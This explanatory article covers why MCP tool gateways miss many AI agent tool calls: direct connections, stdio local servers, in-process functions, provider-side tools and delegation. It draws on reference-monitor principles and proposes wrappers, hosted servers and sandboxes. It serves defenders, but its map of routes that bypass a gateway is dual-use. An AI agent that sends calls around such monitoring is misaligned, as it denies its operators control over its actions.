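# How AI agents' tool calls miss the gateway: coverage gaps in the Model Context Protocol and agent frameworks

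## What a tool gateway is, and what it would take to check every call

A tool gateway is a program that sits between AI agents and the tools they use and decides whether to pass on each call it receives. An AI agent here is a language model running in a loop. It reads a task, requests an action in the outside world, reads the result and continues until the task is finished. Actions range from harmless ones, such as looking up the weather, to consequential ones, such as refunding a customer. A company that connects agents to its ticket system or payment accounts usually wants one place where it can refuse dangerous calls and record the others, and vendors sell gateways for this purpose.

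Many gateways handle Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages. MCP is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. The AI company Anthropic began popularizing it in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) described it as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. That July, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) announced the current version of the standard and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

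The standard carries tool calls but does not enforce security rules on them. The NSA guidance quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Developers who use MCP decide whether to verify identities, limit permissions or keep logs, and the agency found that many implementations leave out authentication or record very little. Its suggested remedies include reverse proxies and middleware firewalls, which are roughly what a tool gateway is.

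### From a model's request to a tool call

A language model only produces text, so another program has to open a file or issue a refund for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks this process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, such as one that issues refunds for lost orders, with a name, a description and a definition of the arguments for each. The model replies with a tool call, structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments (for example, a weather tool with Paris as the location). The application runs its own code with those arguments. It then sends the output back to the model, and the model either writes its answer or requests another call.

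The third step matters most for security. Until the application acts on the model's reply, the refund is only text and no money has moved. Any check on the call has to happen between that reply and the code that acts on it. That code may be a function in the same program, or it may send a message to a remote server, and a checkpoint that works for one can be useless for the other.

### Hosts, clients and servers

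MCP standardizes one way to carry out the third step. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in the protocol. The host is the AI application, and Park's *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (2026) gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor as examples. The server is a program that offers and runs tools. The client is a connector inside the host. Each client communicates with exactly one server, so a host that uses five servers creates five clients.

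Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the two kinds of message that a tool call uses. The client first sends a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and argument definitions of the available tools. When the model picks one, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person selecting them. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

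None of the three roles (host, client and server) is a gateway. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy, and a gateway placed between a client and a server has to act as a server to the client and as a client to the server. This works well enough technically, but the gateway governs only the clients that connect to it. Since each client has its own server, routing one client through the gateway doesn't affect the other clients in the same host.

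In MCP, a transport is a way of sending messages. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, and messages mean the same thing on both. Developers may also write their own transports over any channel that carries messages in both directions.

With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a process on the same machine. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client writes each message as one line to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. The message contains everything about the request, with "no header layer" around it. There is also no web address to which an administrator could redirect the traffic.

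With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently at a web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate web request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to copy the kind of operation and the name of the tool from the body of a tool call into the request's headers, a requirement new in the July 2026 version. Programs between the client and the server can then read both without opening the body. In its preview of that version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project noted that remote servers had previously needed "deep packet inspection at the gateway".

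### Why a relay is not a gateway

A program can sit in the path of every tool call without being able to recognize the calls. Hoop, an access gateway product, offers both connections that only relay traffic and connections that can recognize tool calls, and its documentation explains which to choose. Its "MCP" connection type is a relay. It forwards the web traffic as bytes, which is enough to encrypt the connection, record the session and mask sensitive data. But it cannot distinguish a model calling a tool named `delete_issue` from the same words appearing in the text of a tool's result.

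Hoop's "MCP Gateway" connection type parses each message in both directions, so it can apply rules to specific tools. If an administrator forbids a tool, the gateway removes it from the tool list before the model reads the list. A rule can hold one call for human approval while the rest of the session continues. The gateway also keeps a fingerprint of each tool's description and can end the session if a server changes the description partway through. Its log shows which tools ran and which rules blocked calls, whereas a relay would log only raw requests and responses.

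The new headers narrow the difference somewhat, since even a simple proxy can now refuse a call by tool name. However, an argument appears in a header only if the server's developers marked it for copying. The specification lets them mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not decimal numbers. If the refund amount isn't in a header, the gateway has to read the body to enforce a rule such as "no refund above 200 dollars".

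A proxy that relies on the header also depends on the server to reject any request whose header and body disagree. Servers that follow the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification must do this. The specification advises proxies that enforce policy on headers to reject requests that declare an older version or no version.

Hoop lets customers run a relay and a gateway side by side in front of the same server, so that they can move one connection at a time. This is sensible, but during the move some calls pass only through the relay, which cannot evaluate them. Here, an unmediated call is a tool call that takes effect without a decision from the gateway. That includes calls that only crossed a relay, even though they were logged.

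### The reference monitor and complete mediation

In computer security, a checkpoint that misses nothing is called a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, proposed using a reference monitor to let people with different security clearances share one computer, when any of them might be hostile and able to write programs.

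Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

A gateway can resist tampering reasonably well because it runs as a separate program that the agent has no legitimate reason to modify. The vendor determines its size. But work on the gateway alone can't ensure that it is always invoked, because whether a call reaches it depends on everything around it.

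Anderson also wrote that when checking has to be suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small enough to test. Applied to agents, this means that if calls to a refund function never pass through the gateway, the function is doing the gateway's job, and someone should be able to show that nobody can alter it and that it works correctly in all cases. Few companies would probably hold a helper function to that standard.

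The report's example of failure is the Honeywell 635 computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looked like a reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The check worked as designed on the memory references it covered, but the dangerous operations bypassed it. GCOS III would have been a poor reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

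Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* supplied the wording that security engineers still use. It lists eight design principles, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since. They also noted that complete mediation needs a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". Gateway buyers could easily overlook this requirement, but a gateway that checks every call and misidentifies the source of some does not meet the principle.

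Two of their other remarks apply to gateways. The first is that unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use, because people using a system normally do not look for them. An agent whose calls miss the gateway completes its tasks just as well as one whose calls go through it. The second is that a mechanism should refuse access unless stated conditions are met, so that people who cannot work complain and reveal any mistakes. A gateway can refuse by default only the calls that reach it. Other calls are allowed by default, so no complaint reveals the gap.

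Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings and did not regard them as absolute rules. A company may have good reasons to let harmless calls go unchecked, but it should at least know which calls those are.

### The argument for relying on a gateway

A gateway on the MCP path governs everything an agent does only if every tool the agent uses is an MCP tool. OpenAI's loop already shows that this is not true of agents in general. The usual case for a gateway as the single point of control assumes that agents act on the world only through tools and reach those tools only through MCP. Descriptions of MCP can give the same impression. For example, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a paper on how MCP servers identify their callers, presents the server as "the sole execution endpoint for all agent-initiated actions", which is true only in a system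 where every tool is an MCP tool.

Other researchers make the condition explicit. *Causality Laundering* (2026) introduces a tool proxy called ARM and claims that it has all three properties of a reference monitor. The paper argues that mediation is complete because ARM is the only proxy between the client and the tool server, and under the assumed deployment "there is no alternative path". The reasoning is sound, but it depends almost entirely on that assumption. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents, with a check on every access and not only the first. Their framework puts a firewall between the agent and all outside services, and they assume the defender fully controls how the agent is designed and built. A company that buys its agents from a vendor, or whose staff install their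 own, doesn't have that control.

What would have to be true for there to be no alternative path? At least five things, and they have to hold for every single call:

1. The client sends its calls to the gateway and not straight to the server.
2. The call crosses a network.
3. The call is a protocol message and not a function call inside the agent.
4. The call starts in the customer's network.
5. The agent that the gateway judges is the one on whose behalf the work happens.

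The first premise depends on the client's configuration, because a client connects to whatever server its configuration names. The second fails for stdio calls, which pass between two processes on one machine. The third fails whenever a developer uses OpenAI's loop in the simplest way and has the application run one of its own functions. No MCP client is involved then, so a gateway has no message to parse.

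The customer in the fourth premise is the company that runs the gateway. Some tools run on the model provider's computers, and some connections to outside services start there too. In those cases, the company's network carries the question to the model and the answer back, but the tool call happens outside that network.

The fifth premise is Saltzer and Schroeder's point about the source of a request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* describes how easily MCP loses that information downstream, where a database behind an MCP server authorizes requests on the server's identity alone, without information about the agent that started them. The source can also be lost before the call reaches the gateway, when one agent hands a task to another that has its own permissions.

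One response is that the tool layer is the wrong place for a monitor. *Kairos* (2026) argues that monitors at that layer "see only the actions an agent declares", and puts its own monitor at the boundary of the machine on which the agent runs, where it handles all input and output. Coverage then no longer depends on which interface the agent uses, which would address the second and third premises. It presumably helps less with the fourth, since a search on the provider's computers never crosses that machine's boundary as a search. The paper also acknowledges that seeing an effect does not settle whether to allow it. That often depends on where a request came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and what it was for, which the monitor cannot specify in advance.

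### One agent, 1,000 calls a day

To keep the premises apart, suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day. The retailer has put a gateway in front of its ticket server. The example is invented, and its figures are not an estimate of how real agents divide their calls.

| Calls a day | Where they go | Premise that fails |
|---:|---|---|
| 400 | Ticket server, through the gateway | None |
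| 60 | The same ticket server, directly | 1 |
| 220 | Local file server, over stdio | 2 |
| 150 | Refund function inside the agent's own program | 3 |
| 90 | Web search on the model provider's computers | 4 |
| 50 | Document connector that the model provider runs | 4 |
| 30 | Billing agent, which takes over the task | 5 |

The gateway decides on 400 of this agent's 1,000 calls. Its log still looks complete because it shows 400 calls received and 400 decisions made. The other 600 calls appear only in records kept elsewhere.

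Some of the 600 break more than one premise. For instance, a stdio call also goes straight to its server, which breaks the first premise. It is listed under the second because the obvious fix for the first, changing the address in the client's settings, doesn't work for a server that has no address. The 30 delegated tasks pose a different problem, because the billing agent may well send its own calls through the gateway, which then approves them based on the billing agent's permissions. Nobody has decided whether the customer-service agent should have been able to trigger those payments.

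The counts are also a poor measure of the potential damage. Most of the 220 file operations may be trivial, while all 150 refunds move money. The 60 direct calls are a small share of the total, but they reach the server that the retailer bought the gateway to protect. If the gateway forbids the agent to delete tickets, that rule applies only to the 400 calls that go through it, so the agent can still delete tickets with a direct call.

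## Direct connections from the client to a tool server

A gateway is listed in an MCP client's configuration file as one more server address. The file below lists two servers in the format used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The names are invented.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets":      { "type": "http", "url": "ADDRESS OF THE GATEWAY" },
    "tickets-test": { "type": "http", "url": "ADDRESS OF THE TICKET SERVER" }
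  }
}
```

The two entries differ only in name and address. The client connects to both in the same way and makes both sets of tools available to the model.

The protocol does not require a client to go through a gateway. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the host controls which connections its clients may open, so in practice whoever writes the host's configuration decides whether they use a gateway.

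In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project listed "gateway behavior" among the problems enterprises run into. It put these problems in the priority area that it called the least defined of its four. By August the project reported significant progress in all four areas, mostly through the July version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The new headers in that version make a call easier for a gateway to read, but the client still has to send the call to the gateway.

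An administrator who wants to point every client at the gateway also has no single file to change. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 AI applications on GitHub that use MCP servers and found that 85.2% store their server list in a file, but most use different file names. NextChat, for example, reads `mcp_config.json`, while ChatMCP uses `mcp_server.json` on desktops and the browser's own storage on the web. MCP has no standard way to declare servers like the one package managers impose for declaring a program's libraries.

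### Where Claude Code gets its servers

Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents each source of its server entries. The default is open: according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone running Claude Code "can connect any MCP server they choose". Administrators can impose an allowlist or a fixed set of servers. Until they do, entries can come from any of these places:

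| Source | Who puts the entry there | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Local entry (the default) | The user | One project on the user's machine |
| User entry | The user | All of the user's projects |
| Project file, `.mcp.json` | Anyone who can change the repository | Everyone who works in the repository |
| Plugin | The plugin's developer | Wherever a user enables the plugin |
| Command-line option, `--mcp-config` | Whoever starts the session | That session |
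| Connector from a Claude account | The user or, on business plans, an administrator | Sessions signed in to that account |

Anthropic advises teams to commit the project file to the repository so that everyone gets the same tools. An agent may therefore use a server added by someone its user has never met. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve the project's servers before it connects to them, and files in a freshly cloned repository can't grant that approval. But when a script runs Claude Code non-interactively, or a developer builds an agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, Claude Code loads the servers without a prompt. An unattended customer-service agent would probably run in one of these two ways.

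Plugins can also include servers, which Claude Code starts automatically when the user enables the plugin. Someone who installs a plugin for its other features may not notice that it includes a server.

Users can also copy an entry from elsewhere, such as Anthropic's public directory of servers or a supplier's setup instructions. A user can add any remote server in the directory with one command. Anthropic reviews these servers against its listing criteria but does not audit their security. A copied entry normally contains the server's own address, because outsiders don't know the address of the company's gateway. The client therefore connects directly to the server unless someone edits the entry.

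The same applies to Anthropic's sample file for administrators who want to give every user a fixed set of servers. It lists the servers for GitHub and the error-monitoring service Sentry at their own public addresses. A company that deployed the file unchanged would control which servers load, but calls to those two would not pass through a gateway.

Entries with the same name can also undo a company's choice. Suppose a retailer commits a project file that gives `tickets` the gateway's address, but one developer already has a local `tickets` entry with the ticket server's own address. Local entries take precedence over project entries, so Claude Code uses the developer's entry, and all of that developer's ticket calls miss the gateway. Claude Code warns about the conflict, but the warning appears in the developer's list of servers, where the gateway's administrator won't see it.

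Claude Code checks for duplicates among servers that come with plugins by address, not by name. The gateway and the ticket server have different addresses, so if a plugin adds an entry for the ticket server, Claude Code treats them as two servers and connects to both.

### What counts as a direct connection

Here, a direct connection means that an MCP client's calls reach a server over a network without passing through a gateway the company has authorized to decide whether to allow them. There are two kinds, which need different remedies.

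One kind of direct connection goes to an unregistered server, which is a server the gateway has no entry for. For example, a developer might add a translation service from a public directory. The gateway has no rules for that service and no log of its use. The security team may not know the service exists, and the company has to find it before it can do anything about it.

The other kind of direct connection goes to a registered server that also accepts requests at its own address. The company has written rules for this server, but they apply only to clients that use the gateway's address. Since the company already knows about the server, it can close the gap by configuring the server to reject requests that don't come from the gateway.

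The server can be on the company's internal network, as long as the client can reach its address, but many servers are public. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the internet, cites registry counts of more than 21,000 publicly reachable servers. Those counts don't show how many of the servers have a gateway that their users were supposed to go through, or how many would accept a call from a stranger.

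### The retailer's 60 direct ticket calls

The invented retailer's customer-service agent makes 460 calls a day to the ticket server, 400 through the gateway and 60 directly. Suppose the 60 direct calls come from an entry like `tickets-test`, which a developer added before the retailer bought the gateway and nobody removed. The ticket server is registered, and one of the retailer's rules forbids the agent from deleting tickets.

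One of the 60 calls might begin with a customer asking the agent to remove a duplicate complaint. This gateway, like Hoop's, hides forbidden tools, so its connection shows the model tools for reading and updating tickets but none for deleting them. The `tickets-test` connection shows the server's full list, including `delete_ticket`. The model requests that tool, the client sends the call to the server's own address, and the server deletes the ticket and reports success.

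The gateway removed the deletion tool from one list, so the model could find it only through the direct connection. Nobody tried to get around the rule. In a configuration like this, the calls that the company most wanted to stop would tend to go through the connection without rules.

Three systems could have a record of the calls:

| Log | 400 calls through the gateway | 60 direct calls |
|---|---|---|
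| Gateway | Every call and the decision on it | Nothing |
| Client, if it keeps a log | Calls to `tickets` | Calls to `tickets-test` |
| Ticket service, if it keeps a log | Calls from the gateway's network address | Calls from the agent's network address |

The client probably has some trace of the direct calls, since Majeed and colleagues found that 90.8% of the applications log at least part of what happens when a tool runs. But the log may stay on the machine where the agent runs, and somebody has to collect it and know that `tickets-test` is not the gateway. The client is also unlikely to have stopped the calls, since only 37.2% of the applications require a person to approve a tool call before it runs.

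The ticket service has the best record, provided it logs calls in enough detail. It received 460 calls and the gateway passed on 400, so the retailer can work out that 60 bypassed the gateway. The credential in the `tickets-test` entry determines who appears to have made those 60 calls. If the developer used a personal access token for testing, the service's log attributes the deleted complaint to the developer. If the client and the gateway share a credential, the direct calls may differ from the gateway's only in the network address they came from.

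Subtraction doesn't work for an unregistered server. The gateway's count for it is zero, and the retailer doesn't know whose log to ask for.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the retailer's data team sets up its own gateway and points its clients there. This gateway checks every call, but it applies the data team's rules and writes to the data team's log. Connections through it count as direct because the retailer, which bought a gateway so that it could apply its own rules, never authorized this one. If the retailer approved the second gateway, the connections would no longer be direct, even though the traffic would take the same route. They are also not direct if the data team's gateway forwards its calls to the retailer's gateway, because the retailer's rules still apply.

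A gateway may also have a mode that forwards and logs every call without enforcing any rules, which is useful while administrators are still writing the rules. Calls in this mode go to the gateway, so the connection isn't direct and the first premise holds, but they are still unmediated, like calls that cross a relay. An administrator can end this mode by changing a setting on the gateway, whereas ending a direct connection means finding the client or changing the server.

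The hardest case is an approved server whose address later leads somewhere else. In Claude Code, this can happen without any change to the configuration file that the security team reviewed, because a server's address can contain an environment variable, a value that the program reads from the user's machine. If the variable changes from the gateway's address to the ticket server's, the connection becomes direct. Claude Code's own list of servers shows the variable's name, not the address it holds. Determining whether a connection is direct therefore requires checking where the calls actually go.

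The change can also happen behind the gateway. If the server's owner redirects the address or replaces the software, the client's calls still pass through the gateway, but they no longer reach the server the company approved. The NSA guidance warns that a service that was benign when a company approved it could later gain access to sensitive resources without triggering a review. A gateway that keeps fingerprints of tool descriptions would detect a changed description, but not new code behind an unchanged one.

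### How common unregistered servers are

Security guidance often uses the term "shadow MCP servers", after "shadow IT", the older name for technology that employees use without approval. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, includes them as the ninth item in its *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks that is still in beta. It defines them as unapproved or unsupervised deployments outside an organization's formal security governance. Developers and researchers often set them up for experiments, frequently with default credentials or permissive settings. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists them among seven threats specific to MCP.

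Microsoft's *MCP09* illustrates the risk with a story about a data science team that puts a server on the public internet without authentication for a conference demo, then forgets about it. Three months later, an outside researcher finds the server, which holds database credentials for internal systems.

These descriptions mostly cover servers that somebody in the organization set up. The gateway also has no entry for a supplier's public server that a developer adds to a client without deploying anything.

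The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP agents and tools and regularly scanning the network for servers that run outside approved change control. It suggests comparing the results of repeated scans because servers may change ports. These scans should find a forgotten demo on the company's own network, but they will not find a supplier's server on the internet. To find that, the company has to look at its clients' configuration or at outgoing traffic.

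To measure how common unregistered servers are, a researcher would need a list of the servers that clients call and a list of the servers registered with the gateway, both from the same companies. The studies described here include at most part of the first list.

The figures from inside companies come from Snyk, which sells tools for finding and governing MCP servers. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% used two or more AI coding environments. In its product announcement, Snyk describes the data as anonymized telemetry from nearly 9,700 developer environments, the most heavily equipped of which ran more than 80 servers at once.

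The figure suggests that direct connections are possible on about half of developers' machines, although the sample, while large, wasn't random. Some of the installed servers may be registered, and the figure doesn't separate remote servers from those that run on the developer's machine. It is also not known how many of the developers with installed servers had a gateway, or how many of their servers it covered.

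Later work can overstate this evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Snyk's data as showing that MCP servers "were found" on developer machines outside the central inventory, but Snyk's own summary says only that servers "may be installed" there.

Canale and Soulis also relay the same vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organization's real AI use. That estimate comes from customers of the vendor's discovery product, who presumably bought it because they suspected they were missing something. It also covers all AI use, not only MCP servers, so it does not show that two thirds of MCP servers are unregistered.

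Academic researchers have better access to public code than to company laptops. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) used a crawler to read twelve standard configuration paths, including `.mcp.json`, in repositories that appeared to use MCP. The crawler collected 9,200 server entries, so project files are clearly a common way to share servers. The researchers matched 5,975 of the entries to server projects they had found in directories, package registries and code searches.

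An entry can fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a private server or an ambiguous name, so the other 3,225 entries are not necessarily shadow servers. Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet evaluated how accurate their matching is. They also caution that an entry shows only that somebody configured a server, not that an agent used it.

A company can get closer to an answer by reading the right configuration files. Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows that collects server entries from the user's profile, where Claude Desktop, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor each keep their own file. The version they evaluated does not read configuration files inside projects. If a colleague commits a server entry to a shared repository, the detector misses it on every machine with a copy, so the company would also have to search its repositories.

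## Local tool servers started by the client

The retailer's agent makes 220 calls a day to a file server that its client starts on the same machine. The client's configuration lists a command for each local server and an address for each remote one. The names below are again invented.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": { "command": "file-server", "args": ["/srv/returns"] }
  }
}
```

The command is the program to run, and the argument is the folder it should work in.

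### How a stdio call travels

As Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes, the client runs the command as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program starts and manages. To call a tool, the client writes one line of JSON to that program's standard input. If a customer asks about returning a laptop, the line might look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"read_file","arguments":{"path":"electronics.txt"}}}
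```

A real message also has metadata fields for the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server reads up to the line break, opens the file and writes the file's text and the same `id` as one line to its standard output. The client uses the `id` to match each reply to its call, because all messages from the server share one channel.

The server may also write log messages to a third stream, standard error. The client can save or ignore these messages, so the server's own record of its actions may be lost.

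If the server process stops unexpectedly, the client should restart it and can retry any lost calls. So if a security team kills an unapproved server's process, the client will probably restart it. To stop the server permanently, the team has to remove its entry from the configuration.

The streams are usually pipes, which are buffers in the operating system's memory, so the line never becomes network traffic and no network device can detect it. A firewall would at least record that the two machines had connected when the agent made its 60 direct calls to the ticket server, but the 220 file calls leave no record on the network.

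The headers that the July 2026 version of MCP introduced don't help either, because stdio messages don't have headers. A proxy rule that refuses requests by the tool name in the header wouldn't work on these messages, even if someone found a way to put the proxy in the path.

A call can also have only one of these problems. Developers can send the same lines of JSON over a TCP connection between two machines. A gateway could then receive them but would have to parse each line. A local server can also use HTTP. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an "all-local" deployment in which the client and server share a machine and communicate over stdio or HTTP. An HTTP request from a machine to itself has headers but doesn't cross the company's network, so the second premise still fails, although the administrator can at least change the address the client connects to.

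### The server's privileges and credentials

The Coalition for Secure AI says local stdio deployments have "process-level isolation" but need careful management of file access. Running as a separate process from the client doesn't give the server separate permissions. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises clients to warn users that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client. On a developer's laptop, the server can therefore normally open any file the developer can.

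The retailer's configuration passes `/srv/returns` to the program as an argument, and a well-written file server will stay inside that folder. But the operating system doesn't enforce the limit unless someone sets up a separate restriction, so a faulty or malicious server can still read files outside the folder.

Local servers also handle credentials differently. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines an optional procedure for a client to get permission to use a restricted server over HTTP. Servers that use stdio should not follow this procedure and should instead "retrieve credentials from the environment", a set of named values that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. Developers commonly use these values for passwords and access tokens.

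A stdio server starts with whatever credentials are in its environment. There is no MCP sign-in where the company could refuse access, and the gateway neither issues nor receives the credentials.

The environment may also contain credentials that the server doesn't need. A subprocess inherits its parent's entire environment unless the parent limits what it passes on. Suppose the retailer's refund function, which runs inside the agent's own program, reads its payment key from the environment. If the client passes everything on, the file server also receives that key and could issue refunds, even if the 220 file calls it handles are trivial.

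The Model Context Protocol project has not finished work on these problems. The charter of its Security Interest Group covers secrets handling and process isolation for stdio, where the HTTP authorization rules do not apply.

The project's guidance recommends stdio for local servers, though, because it limits access to just the client that started the server. Other programs on the machine may be able to connect to a local HTTP server, so the guidance recommends protecting one with a token or a restricted channel. A company that converts its local servers to HTTP to see their traffic gives up this restriction and has to add the protection itself.

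### The call and what the server does next

A gateway can miss two things here: the call to the server, and what the server then does on disk or over the network.

The company's network shows neither the call to the retailer's file server nor the server's file access, because the call goes through a pipe and the server reads a local disk. A call to a local server for an outside translation service also goes through a pipe, but the server then contacts the service over the internet, and a firewall can record that connection. The record shows encrypted traffic to the service's address, but not which tool the model called, and it may not show whether the traffic came from an agent or from a person's browser.

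Suppose instead that the gateway does receive the file calls and approves a request to read `electronics.txt`. The server opens that file and, because of a bug, also opens a file of customer addresses. The gateway's log correctly shows one approved call but has no entry for the second file, because opening it was not a tool call.

Remote servers have this second problem too, since a gateway can't see what the ticket server does inside its database. But the ticket server runs on another machine under another account, so it can't open the user's files, while a local server usually can. Checking the call therefore gives less protection when the server is local, unless something else limits the server's access.

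### The 2026 dispute over launch commands

Starting a stdio server is itself consequential because the client runs a program before it sends any tool call. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that MCP handles this step unsafely. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers found user input could pass unchecked into a command that the software then ran. They traced the problem to MCP's official development kits and argued that developers who build on those kits inherit it.

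The research led to more than ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The affected products included LiteLLM, LangFlow and Windsurf. The 200,000 is an estimate of how many servers were exposed. OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable, according to *Ox Security Report* on the security blog flyingpenguin.

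Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behavior "expected". OX also relayed a longer statement in which Anthropic described the design as a secure default, but VentureBeat points out that "expected" is the only word Anthropic gave on the record. Other developers took a similar position. The makers of FastMCP, a toolkit for MCP servers, said in a reply reproduced by flyingpenguin that stdio starts a subprocess by design. LangChain, which makes an agent framework, said each application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input.

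The security company ARMO also defended the design, arguing that stdio is no more dangerous than installing a software package and that teams should treat MCP servers like packages. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* grants that this argument has technical substance but calls it "practically irrelevant" because the same kind of flaw appeared in one product after another.

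The two sides mostly agree about what the software does but disagree about who should check the command. The comparison with packages is convincing when the person who chooses the command also controls the machine, since that person could run the program anyway. It is much weaker when an application lets outsiders supply part of the command, because a stranger can then influence what runs on someone else's computer. Whoever is to blame, leaving the check to each developer seems to work poorly, since the flaw appeared in so many products.

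The MCP project's security guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact, full command and get explicit approval before running it. This doesn't help much with an unattended agent, which has no user to ask.

Whoever is right, a gateway that checks only tool calls can't block the command that starts a local server, because the command runs before the first message. Even a gateway that read every line in the pipe would be too late. The check has to happen in the client, the operating system or whatever else starts the process.

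### Ways to bring local servers under control

There are four common remedies, and they differ in whether anything decides on the call and in what limits the server afterwards.

| Remedy | What decides on each call | What limits the server's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway launches the server | The gateway | The permissions that the gateway's operator gives it |
| A wrapper sits in front of the server's command | The wrapper, if it checks individual calls | The user's permissions |
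| The server moves to a remote host | The gateway, if the client uses its address | The permissions of an account on that host |
| The server runs in a sandbox | Nothing | The sandbox |

#### The gateway launches the server

In the first arrangement, the client connects to the gateway over the network, and the gateway runs the command and writes to the server's standard input. Each call therefore passes through the gateway before it reaches the server over stdio. TrueFoundry, which sells an MCP gateway, supports this for what it calls hosted stdio servers. Clients reach those servers through Streamable HTTP, so the client's configuration includes an address and the calls have headers.

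The server can then read only the files on the machine where it runs. This is fine for a tool that queries a shared database, but a developer who wants an agent to edit code on a laptop will probably keep a local file server.

Hoop offers a second option for this reason. Its ordinary `stdio` connection runs the server next to the Hoop component that inspects messages. The documentation recommends this for servers that are the same for everyone. Its `client-stdio` connection runs the same command on the connecting user's machine, and the documentation recommends it for file servers and the version-control tool Git. Inspection stays where it was and "only the process moves". A call to a file server may therefore go from the laptop to Hoop for inspection, then back to the laptop to run.

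This solves the file problem and still lets the gateway decide whether to allow each call. But the server again runs on the user's machine, and Hoop recommends this option for servers that need the user's own files and credentials. If the server reads more than the call specifies, inspecting the messages won't reveal it. The developer may also still have an older entry that starts the same server directly, and calls through that entry miss the gateway.

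Running the server beside the gateway creates a different problem, because the gateway's operator now runs other people's code close to the program that is supposed to check it. This makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that the checker be tamper proof. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires stdio servers to run in containers, partly for isolation.

#### A wrapper runs in front of the server

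A wrapper is a program that the client starts in place of the real server. The retailer's entry might become:

```json
"files": { "command": "call-checker", "args": ["file-server", "/srv/returns"] }
```

The client starts `call-checker`, which starts `file-server` and sits between the client and the server. It reads each line from the client and either passes it on or returns an error. The server doesn't have to change, and the files stay where they are. If the company has authorized this wrapper to decide on every call, the wrapper is effectively a small gateway on the user's machine, and the call is mediated without crossing a network.

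JFrog, a company that manages software packages, sells a version of this for whole organizations. Its *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a local proxy called Agent Guard. An administrator approves servers in JFrog's catalog, and Claude Code accepts only one MCP server command, the one that starts Agent Guard. Claude Code then reaches the approved servers through the proxy and blocks any other server a developer adds.

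The control that JFrog describes there limits which servers a developer may use, so it deals with many of the unregistered servers discussed above. But approving a file server doesn't settle whether it may delete a particular file. A company that wants complete mediation needs a wrapper that also allows or blocks individual calls, and it should confirm that the wrapper does this before counting the calls as covered.

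Unlike a remote gateway, a wrapper normally runs under the same account as the user, the client and the server, so any of them may be able to interfere with it. Its integrity also depends on where it comes from. JFrog's sample settings fetch Agent Guard from a package registry without specifying a version, so the registry greatly affects which code does the checking. JFrog lets companies use their own internal registry instead, which seems sensible for a program that checks tool calls.

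The wrapper also covers only the clients that start it. If a developer uses Claude Code and a second client with its own server list, the Claude Code settings don't affect the second client. Even in Claude Code, the wrapper checks only messages to the server, so it can check the request for `electronics.txt` but not which files the server opens.

#### The server moves to a remote host

A company can also run a server at a web address instead of over stdio. The model can use the same tools as before. The gateway can register the server like any other, and the server can use MCP's authorization procedure.

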